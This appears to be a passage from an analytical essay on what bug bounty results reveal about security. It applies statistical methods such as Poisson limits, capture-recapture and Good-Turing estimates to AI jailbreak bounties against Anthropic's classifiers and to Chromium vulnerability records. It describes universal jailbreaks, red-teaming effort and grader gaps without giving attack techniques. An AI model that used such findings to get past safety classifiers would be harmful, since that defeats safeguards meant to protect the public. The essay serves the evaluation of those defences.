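OpenAI raised its biology reward from $25,000 to $50,000, which looks like a step in such an auction. But outsiders can't work out a price from the increase without knowing whether anyone claimed the earlier rewards.

### What the argument needs

An unclaimed reward is a good guide to the cost of an attack only if all of these are true:

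- People who could break the system know about the reward.
- The company lets them enter, and they have had enough time to search.
- They would rather claim the reward than sell the flaw or keep it for themselves.
- They trust the company to pay for a valid report.
- The company has repaired every flaw it knows about.

Few programmes meet all these conditions. Anthropic invited only about half the applicants to its first jailbreak bounty. Google nearly quadrupled its payment for brutecat's phone-number flaw, but only after he appealed.

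When hunters doubt they will be paid, an unclaimed reward is weaker evidence that flaws are expensive to find. Suppose the reward is R, and a hunter who finds a flaw has a chance s of being paid, after allowing for duplicates and disputes. A hunter who cares only about average earnings will search if the expected cost of finding a flaw is below s × R. If a $50,000 reward goes unclaimed and s is 0.4, the expected cost is probably above $20,000, but it could be well below $50,000. Hunters who dislike risk would search only if the expected cost were even lower.

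Some people who find a flaw would rather sell it than claim the bounty. Financial Cryptography's *The Market Price of a Vulnerability* (2006) reports that Russian hackers sold code for exploiting a Windows flaw for $4,000 to anyone who would pay. Someone who finds three buyers at that price earns $12,000, more than a single $10,000 bounty. Schechter argued that the company would still learn about the flaw, because one of the buyers could pay $4,000 and then claim the $10,000. He noted that this works only if people can report flaws anonymously. Anthropic and OpenAI have good reasons to vet the people who enter their biology bounties, but vetting rules out this kind of resale.

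Schechter's method also depends on reports eventually stopping. Rescorla (2004), in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, could not rule out that people find flaws in a piece of software at a constant rate for many years. Google was still fixing hundreds of flaws per Chrome release in late 2026. An unclaimed reward for a narrow task, such as finding a universal jailbreak, is therefore more informative than an unclaimed reward for finding any flaw in a browser.

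Even if outsiders break a system, an unclaimed bounty may still mean that breaking it costs more than the reward. Anthropic offered up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak of its two-stage classifiers, and no bounty hunter had found one that answered every question, but experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks. At about $72 an hour, the rate implied by Finifter and colleagues' old salary figure, $35,000 pays for about 490 hours of work. Cunningham and colleagues don't say what the experts' search cost, but if it was more than $35,000, breaking the system did cost more than the reward.

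Even a correct price would not measure the danger to users. Greenstadt, Malan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Approaches to Software Security & Information Privacy*, point out that risk also depends on how many potential adversaries there are. A cost of $50,000 might deter a petty thief but would hardly deter a government.

### No finds in 3,000 hours

Hunters spent over 3,000 hours on Anthropic's first jailbreak bounty and found no universal jailbreak by the company's strictest definition. If hunters find such jailbreaks at random at a constant rate of r per hour, the chance of finding none in T hours is e^(−rT). This chance falls to 5 per cent when rT is about 3, so the 95 per cent upper limit on the rate is about 3 ÷ T. For 3,000 hours, that limit is about one jailbreak per 1,000 hours.

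A system at this limit could still be rather weak. At one jailbreak per 1,000 hours, ten people working 40 hours a week would find one every two and a half weeks on average. To lower the limit to one per 10,000 hours, hunters would have to search for 30,000 hours without finding a jailbreak. Anthropic's first programme paid roughly $20 an hour, and at that rate the search would cost about $600,000.

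Sharma and colleagues estimated the hours by dividing the usage logs into blocks of time, counting the blocks in which each person was active, and adjusting the total using a survey of hunters. They warn that self-reporting may have inflated the total. If their central estimate of 4,720 hours is right, the limit falls to about 0.64 jailbreaks per 1,000 hours.

In the later public challenge, people found one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. At that rate, hunters in the first programme would have had a 44 per cent chance of finding none in 3,000 hours. The two results are therefore compatible, even without allowing for the differences between the tests.

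Both results also depend on what counts as a find. If Anthropic had counted all four teams that passed every level of the public challenge, the rate would have been about 1.1 finds per 1,000 hours instead of 0.27. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) was disappointed that the first programme's goal was a single universal jailbreak, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps.

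The assumption of a constant rate is a bigger problem. It treats 3,000 people searching for an hour each as equivalent to one person searching for 3,000 hours. Anthropic's first programme had about 183 active hunters, so 3,000 hours averages about 16 hours each. A hunter in a later programme needed 100 hours to find a jailbreak that got the model to answer every question. If a jailbreak takes that long for one person to find, 183 people could each spend 16 hours on it and all fail. Some hunters must have searched for much longer than the average, but the total doesn't show how many.

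Counting people instead of hours avoids this assumption. If none of 183 hunters succeeds, the 95 per cent upper limit on the share of similar people who would succeed with similar effort is about 1.6 per cent. Among 10,000 such people, that limit allows for about 160 successes.

### One find in 198,000 attempts

Hunters found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts against Anthropic's production classifiers, or 0.005 per thousand. To get a 95 per cent upper limit from one find, a statistician looks for the expected number of finds, m, at which the chance of seeing no more than one is 5 per cent:

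e^(−m) × (1 + m) = 0.05

The answer is about 4.74, which over 198,000 attempts gives an upper limit of about 0.024 per thousand, or one in 42,000. The true rate could therefore be nearly five times the observed one.

The limit is even higher than the rate Cunningham and colleagues observed for the last-generation classifiers, 13 finds in 695,000 attempts, or 0.019 per thousand. If the two versions were equally vulnerable, there would be about a 15 per cent chance of at most one of the 14 finds being in the production version. The production version is probably better, but these counts alone don't establish it.

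The number of attempts is a poor measure of effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that hunters spent 1,736 hours on the production version, which averages one attempt every 32 seconds. Many attempts were probably small variations on the same idea. A hunter who wrote a program to send each prompt ten times would lower the finds per attempt without making the system any safer.

The result is less reassuring when measured by hours of searching. No hunter found a jailbreak of the production version that answered all eight questions, but they searched for only 1,736 hours, so the upper limit on the rate of finding one is about 1.7 per 1,000 hours. This limit is higher than the first programme's because the search was shorter.

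Such limits can mislead, as they did for the two-stage classifiers. Bounty hunters made 569,000 attempts without finding a universal jailbreak, one that gets answers to every question, which puts the upper limit on their success rate at about one per 190,000 attempts. The experts still found universal jailbreaks. The limit applies only to people who search as the bounty hunters did, and the experts had different skills and tools.

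A test also has to detect any success. As Böhme (2018) points out in *Assurance in Software Testing*, statistical guarantees from automated testing cover only the kinds of flaw that the test can detect. During the public challenge, Anthropic's automatic grader refused to grade about 1 per cent of all submissions, and 10 per cent of those for the fourth question. Anthropic found that rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome for 0.26 per cent of all submissions. It re-graded the work of two people who had passed the seventh question but not the eighth, because a grading error there could have hidden another success.

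### Two teams that find some of the same flaws

A company also needs to know how many flaws are left because, as Geer (2015) explains in *The Undiscovered*, removing one of six flaws makes a system noticeably safer, while removing one of 6,000 makes almost no difference. Spring (2023), in *An analysis of how many undiscovered vulnerabilities remain in information systems*, likewise argues that a sensible strategy for managing flaws depends on how many remain undiscovered.

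Geer borrows a method from biologists who count frogs in a pond. They catch some frogs, mark them and let them go, then catch another group and see how many have marks. This is called capture-recapture, and two teams looking for flaws can do something similar. Suppose one team finds 40 flaws, another finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30 per cent. If it also found 30 per cent of all the flaws, its 30 finds imply a total of 100:

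total = 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100

The teams found 58 different flaws between them, which leaves an estimated 42 unseen. The estimate is very uncertain because the numbers are so small. A standard formula gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly 65 to 129 for the total number of flaws, which would leave between 7 and 71 unseen.

Dividing by the wrong team's total is an easy mistake. In an example from Microsoft's *Estimating Hidden Bug Count*, the internal team finds 40 bugs and outsiders find 20, four of which the internal team also found. The post puts the total at 100 by treating the four as 20 per cent of the known bugs. They are 10 per cent of the internal team's 40, so the post's formula gives 200.

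A more serious weakness is that some flaws are much harder to find than others. Suppose a system has 200 flaws. Each team has a 50 per cent chance of finding any shallow one and a 5 per cent chance of finding any deep one:

| | Shallow | Deep | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws in the system | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Average number each team finds | 30 | 7 | 37 |
| Average number both teams find | 15 | 0.35 | 15.35 |
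| Flaws that neither team finds | 15 | about 126 | about 141 |

The formula gives a total of 89 flaws (37 × 37 ÷ 15.35), less than half the true number. That estimate implies that about 30 flaws remain unseen, when the actual number is about 141, most of them deep.

Geer relays a suggestion from earlier research to sort flaws into groups of similar difficulty and estimate each group separately. This would work for the shallow flaws in the example. But the two lists would usually have no deep flaws in common, and the formula would then require dividing by zero and give no estimate for the flaws that matter most to critics of bounties.

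Research on software inspections, in which people read a design or program to look for faults, has found the same bias. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam report in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* that capture-recapture underestimates the number of faults that remain, and they suggest correcting the estimate with a factor based on experience. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* reports that no version of the method is accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. Geer recommends starting with at least three independent penetration tests of the same target.

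The result can be wrong without any sign of it. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used the method on a problem with a known answer, estimating how many of an AI agent's actions three incomplete logs had missed. When the logs lost entries at random in a simulation, the 95 per cent interval contained the true total 95 per cent of the time. When Theodoro made the losses a fifth higher for actions that one of the logs couldn't record, the interval was hardly any wider but contained the true total only 19 per cent of the time. Deep flaws could likewise make a security team's estimate wrong without the team noticing.

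The estimate can also be too high if the two teams deliberately search different parts of a system, because their lists will overlap less. With four shared flaws instead of 12, the estimated total would be 300. Google now asks Chrome hunters for flaws that add to its internal finds, so the overlap between the two sets of flaws would be a poor basis for this calculation.

Geer describes another method that suits bounties better in one respect, because it assumes that flaws are removed once they are found. Suppose hunters report 78 flaws in one month and 57 in the next, and engineers fix them all. If effort stayed the same, the second month's total was 27 per cent lower because the first month's 78 reports had removed 27 per cent of the flaws, which means the system started with about 290. But hunters often leave for newer programmes, and a fall in effort would look the same as a fall in the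 number of flaws.

### Flaws that only one person has reported

The Good-Turing estimate uses duplicates differently, to estimate the chance that the next report will describe a new flaw. It divides the number of flaws reported exactly once by the total number of reports. For example, a programme might have received 100 reports, of which 40 describe flaws that nobody else reported and 60 describe 20 flaws reported three times each. The estimated chance that the next report will describe a new flaw is then 40 ÷ 100, or 40 per cent.

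Rare finds can be a guide to what nobody has found yet. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought this idea from ecology to fuzzing, where it can be useful even if the fuzzer finds no flaws. If 10 million fuzzer inputs produce 50 kinds of program behaviour exactly once each, the chance that the next input produces a new kind of behaviour, which could be a crash, is about five in a million.

The Chromium records that Atefi and colleagues collected contain 25,358 reports, of which 3,905 are duplicates. That leaves 21,453 distinct flaws. The totals don't show how many of these have duplicates, but they do set limits:

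- If each duplicate concerns a different flaw, 17,548 flaws have only one report, and the estimate is 0.69.
- If all the duplicates concern the same flaw, 21,452 flaws have only one report, and the estimate is 0.85.

Most new reports would therefore describe new flaws. If the rediscovery rates for stable and development releases also held for the many reports that don't record a release, the range would narrow to between 0.77 and 0.81.

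Quick repairs make the estimate too high. If a system has 100 equally shallow flaws and its engineers fix each one as soon as someone reports it, nobody can report the same flaw twice, so the estimate stays at 1. Even after the hundredth report, when no flaws remain, it would still predict that the next report will be new. Chromium's engineers are slower than this, but Atefi and colleagues found that about a fifth of flaws had a patch within five days.

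Böhme also gives a formula for the number of undiscovered species, which squares the number of species seen once and divides the result by twice the number seen exactly twice. For Chromium, it gives at least 39,000 undiscovered flaws. This figure can't be used to estimate how many flaws are in the browser today, because the records cover 14 years of changing code and every quick repair pushes the figure up.

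Hunters also don't search at random. They read one another's reports, copy successful techniques and avoid areas where they expect duplicates. Modern fuzzers adapt too, by concentrating on inputs that look promising. Böhme ran one on six programs for a total of 8.2 months and found the estimates still reasonably accurate. But a fuzzer tries millions of inputs, and its choices are much simpler than a person's. Even for fuzzing, *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) was still proposing ways to check such estimates.

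### Why severe, deep flaws are the hardest to estimate

Statistical estimates of this kind treat the flaws already found as a sample of all the flaws present. Deep flaws are underrepresented in that sample because they are hard to find. A programme could receive hundreds of reports that provide no information about a flaw that only a few people in the world know how to look for.

Suppose that one person in 100 has the right background to find a particular jailbreak. A group of 183 hunters would then have a 16 per cent chance of including nobody with that background. In that case, giving the group another month would not help much, but adding someone with the right background might turn up the jailbreak in a week.

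Shared methods add to the problem. If two teams use the same scanner, one might find 40 flaws and the other 30, with 28 in common. Capture-recapture then gives an estimated total of about 43, of which the teams have found 42. Only one flaw appears to remain, no matter how many the scanner can't detect.

The records may also omit severe flaws, because attackers who find one have a strong reason to keep it secret. The number of duplicates among critical flaws is hard to interpret too, as with Chromium, because quick repairs lower it while high rewards raise it.

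### Bounty results as evidence of safety

AI companies use bounty results to argue that a model is safe enough to release. Sharma and colleagues ran the first jailbreak programme under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. When Anthropic announced the results in 2025, the policy allowed it to release models with such capabilities if its safeguards reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Anthropic hoped its classifiers would reduce the risk from jailbreaks to that level.

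Whether a result is good enough depends on how hard attackers will try. Suppose a company expects 50 groups to spend 500 hours each trying to break its model, or 25,000 hours in all. An upper limit of one jailbreak per 1,000 hours would allow for 25 successes. To bring that below one, hunters would need to search for about 75,000 hours without finding anything. Bans and repairs would slow real attackers, but the company would need separate evidence of how well they work.

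Comparisons between versions are more reliable than claims about a single version, provided that similar hunters test both under the same rules. Many of the weaknesses in the estimates would then affect both results in much the same way. Anthropic's comparison does not meet these conditions because the company changed the rewards and half of the questions partway through.

A bare statement that nobody found a universal jailbreak leaves out most of what an outside evaluator needs. These details would help:

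| What to publish | How an evaluator could use it |
|---|---|
| Hours spent by each hunter, without names | To see whether anyone searched long enough to find a deep flaw |
| Hunters' experience, tools and how the company chose them | To judge whether likely attackers would be more capable |
| Number of attempts, and how many were automated | To avoid mistaking repetition for effort |
| Questions, pass marks, rewards and any changes to them | To see what counted as a find and what hunters had reason to look for |
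| Partial finds, and finds from outside the bounty | To check whether the hunters missed something that others found |
| Number of people who found each flaw, and the date of each repair | To use duplicates without being misled by quick repairs |

The company may have to keep the questions private if they are dangerous, but it can still publish how many there were and how hard they proved to be.

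Totals also don't show when the flaws were found. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents, uses discovery curves, which plot the chance of having found a jailbreak against the number of attack strategies tried. Two models might both fail on half of the harmful tasks after ten strategies, but one might fail mostly on the first strategy and the other mostly on the tenth. A company running a bounty could plot the same kind of curve against hours instead of strategies. If hunters were still finding new jailbreaks in the last week, the company would have little reason to think they had found most of them.

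A company could also measure how good its hunters are by planting flaws in a private test version. If they found four of ten, they would have about a 60 per cent chance of missing a similar real flaw. The company would have to include some deep flaws, which are difficult to invent, or the hunters would appear better than they are.
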